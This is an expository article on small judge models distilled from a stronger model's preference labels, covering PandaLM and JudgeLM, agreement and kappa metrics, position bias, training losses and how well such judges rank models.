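# Small judge models distilled from a stronger model's preference labels, and how far they transfer

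## What a distilled judge is and the argument for using one

A distilled judge is a small language model trained to predict which of two answers a larger model would prefer. The larger model is called the teacher and the small one the student judge. Developers use such judges to compare chatbots, choose between versions of one system and label training data for the next version. In the standard early example, *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a judge on verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

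### Why models judge other models

A short program can't mark open-ended writing the way it marks a multiple-choice test, because two good answers may have hardly a phrase in common. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots. One of its tasks is to write a travel post about Hawaii. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer, and most open-ended questions have no reference answer. People can mark the answers, but they are slow and have to be paid. Zheng and colleagues paid their markers, mostly graduate students, about a dollar a question.

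Their alternative was to show the question and the answers to a strong model and ask it for a verdict, a practice they called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM for large language model). On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human expert in 85% of cases, while two human experts agreed in 81%. With ties counted, those figures fall to 66% and 63%. The practice has since become routine. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 general-purpose models through the same benchmark in the spring of 2026 and found 79% to 85% agreement with people, again excluding ties, which is about the same as GPT-4's result three years earlier.

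The cost of using a large judge grows with the number of pairs it compares. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives the total as N × (α × B_in + β × B), where N is the number of judgments, B_in and B are the lengths of the prompt and of the judge's output in tokens (the word fragments by which vendors bill), and α and β are the prices per input and output token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 per million output tokens, so reading 100,000 pairs once, with prompts of 1,500 tokens, costs 1,200 dollars. Showing each pair in both orders doubles that, and a 300-token explanation of each verdict adds 1,200 dollars per pass. Norman and colleagues list Qwen 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size), at 0.20 dollars per million input tokens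 in April 2026, which reduces the reading cost to 30 dollars. Smaller models are not always cheaper, though, as the same list has a model of 120 billion parameters at 0.15 dollars.

Laddha and colleagues also object that hosted judges send data outside the developer's network, take time to respond, and change when vendors update them without notice. A small model can run on a single graphics processor on the developer's premises, and its weights stay fixed. Vendors also retire hosted models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared small judges with gpt-4-1106, a version of GPT-4. OpenAI switched that version off on 26 March 2026, according to a post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum, so the comparison can no longer be repeated in full, although the small judges are still available.

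### How a small model learns to judge

In 2023, a small model could not simply replace a stronger one as a judge. Zheng and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, and found that it kept its verdict on at most 16% of pairs when they swapped the order of the answers. Depending on the prompt, 22% to 79% of its outputs were in the wrong format. After they fine-tuned it, continuing its training on 20,000 votes by human users, it kept its verdict on 65% of pairs. Small models have improved a good deal since then. Laddha and colleagues report that Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model with no special training as a judge, gave the right verdict on 89.55% of answers. Its task was easier, though, because it had a reference solution and only had to mark each answer correct or incorrect.

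A distilled judge is a small model (the student) trained on the verdicts of a stronger model (the teacher), whereas Vicuna was trained on people's votes. The developer collects instructions, has several models (the generators) answer them, and shows the teacher two answers to the same instruction at a time. The teacher returns a preference label: first better, second better, or tie. The developer then fine-tunes the student on many such examples to predict the label from the instruction and the two answers. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes the task as a mapping from (Q, R₁, R₂) to (C, V), where Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the responses, C is an optional written explanation, and V is the verdict.

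This is pairwise judging, whereas in pointwise grading the judge scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 5. Pointwise grading scales better, since comparing ten generators on one question takes ten grades instead of 45 pairwise comparisons. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single grades can miss small differences between answers and may shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes. A reward model also scores one answer at a time, usually to train another model.

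The term distillation predates distilled judges and originally meant more than copying verdicts. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks on the full set of probabilities that a large network assigned to every possible label. In their example, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot", and the small network can learn from the ratio between the two something about how the large one generalises. The paper calls these probabilities soft targets and a single correct label a hard target.

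For a judge the difference looks like this. Suppose the teacher gives one pair the probabilities 0.55 for the first answer, 0.40 for the second and 0.05 for a tie, and gives another pair 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. A student that learns from verdicts alone receives the same label, "first better", for both. Write p_T(v) for the teacher's probability of verdict v, p_S(v) for the student's, and v* for the verdict the teacher returned. Training then minimises one of two losses:

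- from the verdict alone: −log p_S(v*), which is lowest when the student puts all its probability on v*;
- from the full probabilities: −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v), summed over the three verdicts, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

The second loss would teach the student that the first pair was a close call. To use it, a developer needs the teacher's token probabilities. Some vendors, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, let users read these, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes. A commercial interface that *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examines shows only the 20 most likely tokens, which would normally be enough for three labels. The larger obstacle is that many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In an experiment in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the probability of such a judge's verdict token never fell below 0.99998 across 279 responses.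 The reasoning has already determined the verdict by then, so the "soft" label is practically a hard one. Soft labels are also not always better for training. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) got better students from a mixture of hard and soft labels than from soft labels alone, although they worked on reasoning and coding and did not train judges.

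### Measuring a judge on ten pairs

A small invented example illustrates the usual measures. It has ten pairs of answers, A and B. People, the teacher and the student each judged every pair with A shown first, and the student judged every pair again with B shown first.

| Pair | People | Teacher | Student, A shown first | Student, B shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A | A |
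| 3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| 6 | B | B | B | B |
| 7 | B | B | A | B |
| 8 | B | B | B | B |
| 9 | tie | tie | A | B |
| 10 | tie | A | A | A |

**Accuracy** is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, which is whichever set of labels the tester chooses to score against. Against people's labels, the student (A shown first) is right on six of ten pairs, or 60%. **Agreement** is the share of verdicts on which two judges match, without assuming that either is right. The teacher agrees with people on 80% of the pairs, and the student agrees with the teacher on 80%. A developer who scores the student against the teacher's labels will therefore report 80% accuracy, while one who scores the same ten verdicts against people's labels will report 60%. Excluding the two pairs that people called ties raises the student's accuracy against people's labels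 to six out of eight, or 75%.

**F1** reveals when a judge neglects one of the labels. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of it that were right, recall is the share of the label's true cases that the judge found, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The student labelled six cases A and was right on three, while people labelled four cases A, so precision is 0.50, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.60. For B, all three are 0.75. The student never predicted a tie, so F1 for that label is zero. The average F1 over the three labels is 0.45, well below the accuracy of 0.60. Gaps of this size occur in practice. On one human-labelled test set, Huang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 64.4% and an F1 of 46.4% for GPT-3.5.

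Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random in its own label proportions. Here p_e is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.40, so the student's kappa against people is 0.33. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro has 84.9% agreement with people on MT-Bench but a kappa of 0.51. Chance doesn't explain the whole drop, because 84.9% agreement on two evenly split labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out.

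**Consistency** is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict when the answers are swapped. The student's verdict changes on pairs 7 and 9, so its consistency is 80%. On both pairs it chose whichever answer came first, which is **position bias**. Norman and colleagues measure this bias as how far the first-placed answer's win rate is from 0.50. The first-placed answer won 12 of the student's 20 judgments, so the bias is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Across their 21 judges, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. High consistency proves little by itself, since a judge that called every pair a tie would score 100%.

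### The argument for substitution

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, examined the use of language models as judges by way of four assumptions behind it: that the models can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. The case for a small distilled judge needs a longer chain, because a second model now stands between the verdict and the people it should represent. It has four premises:

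1. The teacher's verdicts are good enough to stand for people's.
2. A small model can learn to reproduce them.
3. Success on held-out pairs carries over to new cases.
4. The judge stays reliable in the use made of it.

The teacher can stand in for people only if it agrees with them about as often as they agree with one another, on the kind of question the judge will face. Its remaining disagreements must also be random. A student that sees many thousands of labels can average out random mistakes, but if the teacher regularly favours longer answers, for example, the student can learn that preference too. Developers often take it for granted that the teacher meets these conditions. Most existing pipelines either treat a judge's outputs as ground truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

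The second premise requires the student to match the teacher closely on pairs not used in training or tuning, because disagreements can add up. If the teacher agrees with people on 85% of pairs and the student agrees with the teacher on 90%, the student is only guaranteed to agree with people on 75%. The true figure may be higher, depending on whether the two sets of disagreements overlap. The teacher must also be predictable, because a student can't learn to judge quality from labels that depend on the order in which the answers are shown. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers, and it kept the same verdict on only 65% of them when the order was swapped.

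Held-out pairs usually come from the same sources as the training pairs, so the usual test is in-distribution. Transfer requires the judge to work on new kinds of cases as well. Singh and colleagues separate the distribution of questions from the distribution of responses, since either can change without the other. Users bring new questions, and developers release new generators. The format can also change, from pairs to single grades, and the criterion can change from general helpfulness to factual accuracy. The third premise holds only if the student has learned features of good answers that still apply after such changes. A student that had learned a shortcut that happened to work on the training sources would pass the in-distribution test just as well.

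The meaning of reliability in the fourth premise depends on how the judge is used. Suppose a judge has to rank two generators, and people would prefer the first one's answers 60% of the time. A judge that errs at random on 20% of pairs will prefer them 56% of the time, so it still ranks the generators correctly. A judge that errs on only 18% of pairs, but always in favour of the weaker generator, will prefer them 42% of the time and get the ranking backwards, even though it is more accurate. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) lists producing preference data for training among the common uses of judges, and Singh and colleagues add scoring answers during training itself. In that last use, the judge's verdicts affect which answers it sees next, because training pushes the generator towards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it overrates. The judge would therefore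 have to stay accurate on cases that its own errors helped to produce.

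## How PandaLM was built and tested

Wang and colleagues designed PandaLM to help developers choose hyperparameters when fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's weights) and the number of passes through the data. In early 2023 most developers copied the hyperparameters of Alpaca, a Stanford project that had fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model. Those settings may not suit other models, but finding better ones requires training many versions and judging their answers against each other. Wang and colleagues released PandaLM on 30 April 2023 as a judge that a laboratory could run on its own machines, without paying for each verdict or sending confidential data to another company.

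### The training data

The questions came from Alpaca's set of 52,000 instructions. Wang and colleagues generated answers to compare with five open models of nearly equal size (LLaMA-7B, Bloom-7B, Cerebras-GPT-6.7B, OPT-7B and Pythia-6.9B), which can be paired in ten ways. They fine-tuned all five on the same data with Alpaca's hyperparameters, so differences between the answers mostly reflect differences between the underlying models.

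For each pair, the teacher, GPT-3.5, returned a verdict ("1", "2" or "Tie"), a short reason and its own answer to the instruction, which the paper calls the reference response. The prompt listed correctness, conciseness, clarity, comprehensiveness, formality and adherence to instructions as criteria, and logical fallacies, repetition, bad grammar and irrelevance as faults to look for. Some of these criteria conflict, since a comprehensive answer is rarely the most concise one, but the student gets only one overall verdict, with no statement of how GPT-3.5 weighed the criteria.

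GPT-3.5's verdicts depended on which answer came first, even with a carefully written prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore had it judge each pair in both orders and discarded pairs with conflicting verdicts, a procedure known as a swap filter. They started with a million samples and kept 300,000. They describe no other filtering rule, so if the swap filter accounts for all the discarded samples, about 70% of the raw labels depended on the order of the answers.

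The filter removes labels that could teach a student only position bias. It probably also removes most close calls, because order is most likely to change the verdict when two answers are about equally good. The student therefore trains mostly on clear differences and stable ties, but in use it has to judge any pair it is given. A label that survives the filter can still be wrong, because GPT-3.5 can make the same mistake in both orders.

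### What the student learns to write

Wang and colleagues print one training sample, which shows what goes into the student and what should come out.

| | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Instruction | Give an example of a named kind of data |
| | Material to work on | "Qualitative data" |
| | First answer | Customer feedback |
| | Second answer | A customer review |
| Output | Verdict | "Tie" |
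| | Reason | Both answers are correct, and their examples are similar |
| | Reference answer | An interview transcript |

The student learns to write this output one token at a time. Fine-tuning minimises −Σ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the input, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's output, and p_S is the student's probability for the next token given everything before it. If the verdict is one token, the first term is the verdict loss −log p_S(v*), and the remaining terms train the student to reproduce GPT-3.5's reason and reference answer. In the printed sample, the verdict is one of 21 words, so most of the training signal concerns the other 20.

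PandaLM gives its verdict on a new pair before it writes a reason, so the reason can't change the verdict.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on eight A100 graphics processors. They went through the data twice in batches of 128 samples, or about 4,700 updates of the weights. They cut off every input at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words for the instruction and both answers together, so PandaLM-7B was not trained to compare long answers. A later version of the paper adds PandaLM-70B, which is based on LLaMA 2 70B. It is ten times the size of the first model and is small only compared with the big vendors' models.

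### The human test set

For the main test, Wang and colleagues collected labels from people. The questions came from the human evaluation set of Self-Instruct, an earlier project on generating instruction data. The tasks in that set imitate everyday use of nearly a hundred apps and websites, including Grammarly and Wikipedia. In one item in the PandaLM repository, the task is to give the right news category for a headline about a Banksy exhibition. OPT-7B answered "Politics" and Pythia-6.9B answered "Arts & Culture", and all three annotators preferred Pythia's answer.

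Three trained annotators labelled each pair independently. Wang and colleagues threw out the pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed, keeping 999 of about 2,500. The annotators preferred the first answer in 422 of these and the second in 472, and called 105 ties. Cohen's kappa between any two annotators was 0.85 to 0.88 on the 999 pairs.

Discarding these pairs makes the test easier. Wang and colleagues explain that the pairs required extra knowledge or information that was hard to obtain, but they made up three fifths of the original sample, and a judge in ordinary use will have to compare such pairs too. The kappas are high partly because the remaining pairs were chosen for the agreement between annotators, so they overstate how well people would agree on the full 2,500.

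Nobody has published PandaLM's accuracy on the discarded pairs, but *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), whose dataset has five human labels for each conversation turn, gives some idea of the effect of discarding them. A model's two-way grades matched the winning human label 75.5% of the time when only two of the five annotators chose it, and 80% when three or four did. The difference is a few points, but PandaLM's test discarded a much larger share of its data than most tests do.

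The test answers also come from the same five generators as the training answers, with the same fine-tuning. The questions are new to the student, but the answers resemble those in its training data in length, style and typical mistakes, so the test is in-distribution with respect to the answers.

### Scores against people's labels

Wang and colleagues ran every judge twice on each pair, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. The table adds a baseline judge that always picks the second answer, which is the most common label, and kappas calculated from the paper's accuracies and its counts of wins, losses and ties. Those counts are not available for PandaLM-70B.

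| Judge | Pairs right, of 999 | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "second better" | 472 | 47.2% | 21.4% | 0 |
| PandaLM-7B | 592 | 59.3% | 54.6% | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 (the teacher) | 629 | 63.0% | 58.2% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 664 | 66.5% | 61.8% | 0.50 |
| PandaLM-70B | 668 | 66.9% | 69.2% | – |

The paper's best-known claim is that PandaLM-7B has 93.75% of GPT-3.5's evaluation ability and 88.28% of GPT-4's. These percentages are ratios of F1 scores, which overstate a weak judge's ability because they include credit it could get without reading the answers. By the same kind of ratio, using accuracy, a judge that always picks the second answer has 75% of GPT-3.5's ability. A version of PandaLM-7B trained on verdicts alone, without reasons or reference answers, did no better than that judge. PandaLM-7B is 12.0 points more accurate than the always-second judge, while its teacher,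 GPT-3.5, is 15.7 points more accurate and GPT-4 is 19.2. PandaLM-7B's gain is therefore about three quarters of GPT-3.5's and five eighths of GPT-4's. Norman and colleagues recommend correcting for chance by default because of this kind of overstatement. The kappas in the table are all far below the agreement between people on these pairs, which was 0.85 or higher.

The evidence that PandaLM-70B beats GPT-4 is weak. It got four more pairs right out of 999, and the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, or 15 pairs. Its lead in F1 is larger, but the two F1 scores seem to be averaged differently. PandaLM-70B's recall is identical to its accuracy, as happens when each label is weighted by its frequency. Recall and accuracy differ for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggests that their scores weight all three labels equally. Equal weighting lowers the score because ties are rare and hard to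 predict. PandaLM-70B's lead of 39 pairs over GPT-3.5, its teacher, is better evidence, and it suggests that a large enough student can agree with people more often than its teacher does. Wang and colleagues credit PandaLM's performance to the removal of noisy labels and the choice of base model. Other student judges have since scored higher on the same test set.

PandaLM-7B called 297 ties and people called 105, so it called a tie on at least 192 pairs where people picked a winner. Those pairs make up almost half of its 407 errors. GPT-3.5 called 318 ties and GPT-4 called 330. Many of the extra ties may come from the rule that turns conflicting verdicts into ties, but the paper does not separate those from ties that a judge gave in both orders.

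### Tests on new subjects and new models

Wang and colleagues also tested PandaLM on law questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and on biomedical questions from PubMedQA and BioASQ. Open models such as Vicuna and Alpaca wrote the answers it judged. The subjects were new to PandaLM, but the models were only partly new, because one of the five that wrote the answers in its training data was LLaMA-7B fine-tuned with Alpaca's data and settings. Wang and colleagues lacked the time to collect human labels, so they used GPT-4's as the gold labels.

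| Test | PandaLM-7B, accuracy | PandaLM-70B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 47.2% | 66.0% |
| PubMedQA | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| BioASQ | 51.5% | 77.3% |

These figures measure how often PandaLM made the same choice as GPT-4, not how often either preferred the correct answer, which is what matters most in a law exam or a medical question. PubMedQA comes with expert labels that would have allowed such a check. Wang and colleagues had people judge 30 BioASQ samples, and report that PandaLM-7B and GPT-4 both tended to favour Vicuna over Alpaca. Thirty samples are enough to confirm a general tendency but give little evidence of accuracy on single pairs.

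Wang and colleagues compare the scores with the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three labels, which is a weak baseline if one generator usually wins. If GPT-4 had preferred Vicuna's answer on 60% of the pairs, a judge that always chose Vicuna would have beaten PandaLM-7B on the LSAT and BioASQ. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4 preferred Vicuna. The test sizes are also uncertain. The paper describes about 1,000 questions per subject, but exactly 1,000 verdicts can't produce an accuracy of 61.54%, and the reported figures would fit sets as small as 53, 13 and 66 pairs. Scores from sets that small could easily be off by ten points. However, the larger student leads by 15 to 26 points on all three tests, so its advantage is more believable than any single score.

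An appendix reports a test with human labels that compares answers from first-generation LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models, using 100 pairs at each of three model sizes. Of the six models, only the smallest first-generation model had contributed to PandaLM's training data.

| Pairing | People prefer LLaMA 2 | PandaLM prefers LLaMA 2 | PandaLM's accuracy | Always choosing LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B against 7B | 70 | 61 | 71% | 70% |
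| 13B against 13B | 68 | 73 | 68% | 68% |
| 65B against 70B | 56 | 66 | 66% | 56% |

PandaLM picked the same overall winner as people in all three comparisons. Its accuracies are also higher than on the main test, mostly because LLaMA 2 won so often at the two smaller sizes that a judge could have scored 70% and 68% by choosing it every time (last column). Only the comparison of the largest models gives evidence that PandaLM could predict which individual answers people would prefer. In that comparison, PandaLM overstated LLaMA 2's lead, giving it 66 wins and 20 losses, while people gave it 56 and 34.

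### Choosing among 80 settings

The hyperparameter search is the test closest to PandaLM's purpose. For each of the five base models, Wang and colleagues considered 80 settings, which combined four learning rates, two optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight updates), two schedules for lowering the learning rate, and stopping after one to five passes through the data.

Testing every pair of the 80 settings would take 3,160 comparisons per model. Wang and colleagues divided the settings into four blocks of 20, had PandaLM-7B find the best in each by comparing them one after another, and then compared the four winners. This takes 79 comparisons per model. Doing each comparison twice for five models gives 790, close to the 800 they report. If each comparison covered all 170 instructions in their validation set, the search needed about 136,000 verdicts, so it made sense to use a judge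 that is inexpensive to run. But a setting drops out after a single loss, so one wrong result can eliminate the best of the 80.

People then compared the models trained with the chosen settings against models trained with Alpaca's, on the same 170 instructions.

| Base model | Chosen settings win | Alpaca's settings win | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 82 | 21 | 67 |
| Bloom-7B | 79 | 23 | 68 |
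| Cerebras-GPT-6.7B | 88 | 25 | 57 |
| OPT-7B | 68 | 26 | 76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82 | 31 | 57 |

Human judges clearly preferred the chosen settings for all five models, by 80 to 25 on average. GPT-4's judgments favored the same settings by a smaller margin, 47 to 26. The human result is the best evidence in the paper that PandaLM was useful, because the human judges had no part in the search for settings.

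It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from PandaLM's judgment. Alpaca's recipe makes three passes through the data. The winning settings make four passes for LLaMA and five for Bloom, OPT and Pythia, and the paper doesn't give the number for the fifth setting. Training for longer might have produced much of the same improvement without PandaLM. Wang and colleagues report no control that could test this, such as settings drawn at random from the 80 or chosen by another judge.

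The gains also did not carry over reliably to tests with fixed answers. Across four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the average score rose by 1.5 points for LLaMA and 1.0 for Pythia, barely changed for OPT and Bloom, and fell by 0.8 for Cerebras. Yet people preferred the new version of Cerebras most often. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to use subjective judgments alongside benchmarks. It could equally mean that the search improved the style of the answers more than their content.

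### Why a judge that is often wrong can still rank models

PandaLM-7B got two in five test pairs wrong, but its overall winner matched the human choice in nine of the ten matchups between the five models that wrote the responses. The exception was Bloom against Pythia, where people preferred Pythia by 49 to 47 and PandaLM-7B preferred Bloom by 36 to 31.

This is possible because random errors shrink a model's lead without reversing it, as in the earlier example of two generators. To put this generally, leave ties aside and suppose that people prefer model A's answer on a share p of pairs, and that the judge agrees with people on a share a, whichever model wrote the better answer. The judge will then prefer A on a share

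q = ½ + (2a − 1)(p − ½).

A keeps its lead as long as a is above one half, but a smaller lead is easier to lose by chance, so the judge needs more pairs. This table gives the probability that a judge with 70% accuracy puts the two models in the right order:

| How often people prefer A | 170 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 99% |
| 52% | 58% | 69% |

At least 192 of PandaLM-7B's errors were needless ties, which distort a comparison even less than wrong winners do because they count for neither side. For example, people preferred LLaMA to Bloom by 72 to 28. PandaLM's verdicts also put LLaMA ahead, but by a smaller margin of 46 to 29, with 36 ties.

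Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, proved a related result for judges that mark single answers as good or bad. If a judge passes a share t of good answers and a share f of bad ones, then a model with a share g of good answers gets a pass rate of f + (t − f)g. This rises with g whenever t is greater than f, so with unlimited data even a poor judge ranks the models correctly. The proof requires t and f to be the same for every model tested. The result doesn't hold for marks on three or more levels, where more than one ranking can fit the judge's scores alone, even if its error rates never vary.

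Real judges don't always have the same error rate for every model, and Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) warn in *JuStRank* that this may distort their rankings. They had 48 judges rank 63 models and compared the results with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Several small judges, reward models with eight billion parameters, ranked the models about as accurately as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. But the best judges of single answers were not always the best at ranking models.

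Current models show the same pattern. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five of them judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had voted on. The comparisons covered nine models, which form 36 pairs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with the users' votes, but it ordered 34 of the 36 pairs as the users did. Claude Opus 5.5, with a kappa of 0.20, matched the users on 30 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, matched them on 21, compared with 18 expected from guessing. Luna favoured Anthropic's models much more than the users did, and more verdicts would not correct that kind of bias. With up to 100 verdicts, it failed to reliably reproduce the users' preference on 16 of the 23 pairs where they had a clear one.

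All five of these kappas are lower than PandaLM-7B's 0.38, although the models are much newer. The most likely reason is that each of Han and Kim's labels is a single user's vote, whereas PandaLM's test set contains only pairs on which three trained annotators largely agreed.

A correct ranking is also less impressive when the models differ widely in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding search systems of very different quality can raise a judge's ranking score even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. People ranked LLaMA well ahead of PandaLM's other generators and Cerebras last, and seven of the ten pairings include at least one of these two. PandaLM-7B agreed with people on two of the other three pairings, and its margin was never more than six pairs.

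Choosing hyperparameters is a harder case, because the candidates are versions of the same model. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic rankings correlate at over 0.90 with Chatbot Arena across a broad range of models but get much worse when the models perform similarly, as checkpoints of one base model often do. PandaLM-7B's results for LLaMA show how weak the signal can be. People preferred the version with PandaLM-7B's chosen settings by 82 to 21, but PandaLM-7B favored it by only 33 to 27 and rated the other 110 pairs as ties. Sixty tosses of a fair coin would produce a gap at least as large as 33 to 27 about half the time.

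## What the small model is trained to output

PandaLM writes its verdict as text, but a small judge can also output a probability for each label or a score for each answer. The output format affects whether the judge can report a tie, whether the order of the answers can change its verdict, and how long each verdict takes.

### Four training targets

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) includes a training sample that asks how many albums a band called the Rosslyn Mountain Boys, which released two, would have produced if it had released two more. The first answer is "4". The second breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". GPT-4, the teacher, scored the first answer 10 and the second 1, and added a 64-word reason. The table uses invented numbers to show what three kinds of student might output for this pair partway through training.

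| Training target | Student's current output | Probability of the teacher's label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | "10" with probability 0.40, then "1" with probability 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.61, plus the loss on the reason |
| Classification head | 2.0 for "first better", 0.5 for "second better", −0.5 for "tie" | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Scalar reward | 1.2 for the first answer, 0.2 for the second | 0.73 | 0.31 |

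For generated text, the loss is the same as PandaLM's, the sum of −log p_S over every token of the teacher's output. The two scores contribute −log 0.40 − log 0.50 = 1.61. If the student gives each of the 64 words in the reason a probability of about 0.8, the reason contributes 64 × 0.22, or about 14, so most of the training signal again comes from the explanation. The loss also depends on the exact text, so a student that put most of its probability on "9" and "2" would have a high loss even though its verdict was right. The same model can compare, grade and explain, but its output can be in the wrong format. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna-13B did not produce a pair of scores on 77% of JudgeLM's test questions. The fine-tuned judges never failed in this way.

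A classification head is a small layer that replaces the model's word-predicting layer. It turns the model's final internal vector h into one number per label, z = Wh + b, and softmax converts these numbers into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). The training loss is −log p_k, where k is the teacher's label. A judge with this head always returns a valid label after one pass through the model, and its probabilities can help a developer find close calls. But it outputs no reasons, and a new set of labels requires a new head and more training.

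A reward model gives each answer its own score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that the first answer is better:

P(first better) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

When the teacher prefers the first answer, the loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores for the first and second answers. The model scores each answer separately, so their order can't affect the scores. But the formula doesn't cover ties, so a developer has to discard them or extend the formula. It also treats a pair that GPT-4 scored 10 to 1 the same as one it scored 6 to 5. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 100 to every score for one question leaves it unchanged, so a single score doesn't show whether an answer is good.

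Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains a student that writes text, but it uses bad judgments as well as good ones. For each pair x, the developer needs a judgment y⁺ that reaches the right verdict and a judgment y⁻ that reaches the wrong one. The loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where π is the student's probability for a whole judgment, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β controls how far the student has to move to reduce the loss. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising the log-probability of the good judgment by 5 and lowering that of the bad one by 5 brings the loss down to 0.31.

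Singh and colleagues compared DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of answers to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect. GPT-4o wrote several judgments of each pair, which the researchers marked right or wrong using an answer key. The training data, about 70,000 samples, included only pairs with at least one right and one wrong judgment. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge picked the correct answer in both presentation orders, for new questions answered by the same generators. A judge that guessed independently in each order would score 25%.

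| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on good judgments | DPO | Both losses together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 46.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 45.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 71.4% |

The combined loss worked best for all three students, though for Ministral-8B it barely beat DPO alone. For Llama, DPO alone was worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer can't assume that one method will suit every base model. The answer key determined which judgments were right, and GPT-4o only supplied the wording. Essays and emails have no answer key, so a developer who wants a judge for them would need another way to identify bad judgments, such as having the teacher judge each item several times and treating its minority verdicts as bad.

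### JudgeLM

JudgeLM is a family of judges that generate text. Zhu and colleagues drew 105,000 questions from four public instruction collections, gathered answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score random pairs of answers and explain the scores. They used 100,000 questions for training and kept 5,000 for testing. The training judgments cost about $4,000, or four cents each. The students were Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters.

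JudgeLM writes its two scores first and the reason afterwards. The higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie. A developer who only wants verdicts can stop the output after the scores. On one graphics processor, this cut the time to judge 5,000 pairs from 6 hours 40 minutes to 24 minutes, and running eight processors in parallel cut it to three minutes. PandaLM could also be stopped early because it gives its verdict first, although Zhu and colleagues, who timed it at 6 hours 40 minutes, present early stopping as an advantage of JudgeLM over PandaLM. When Wang and colleagues read PandaLM-7B's verdicts directly from its probabilities, without having it write a reason, its accuracy stayed at 59.26%.

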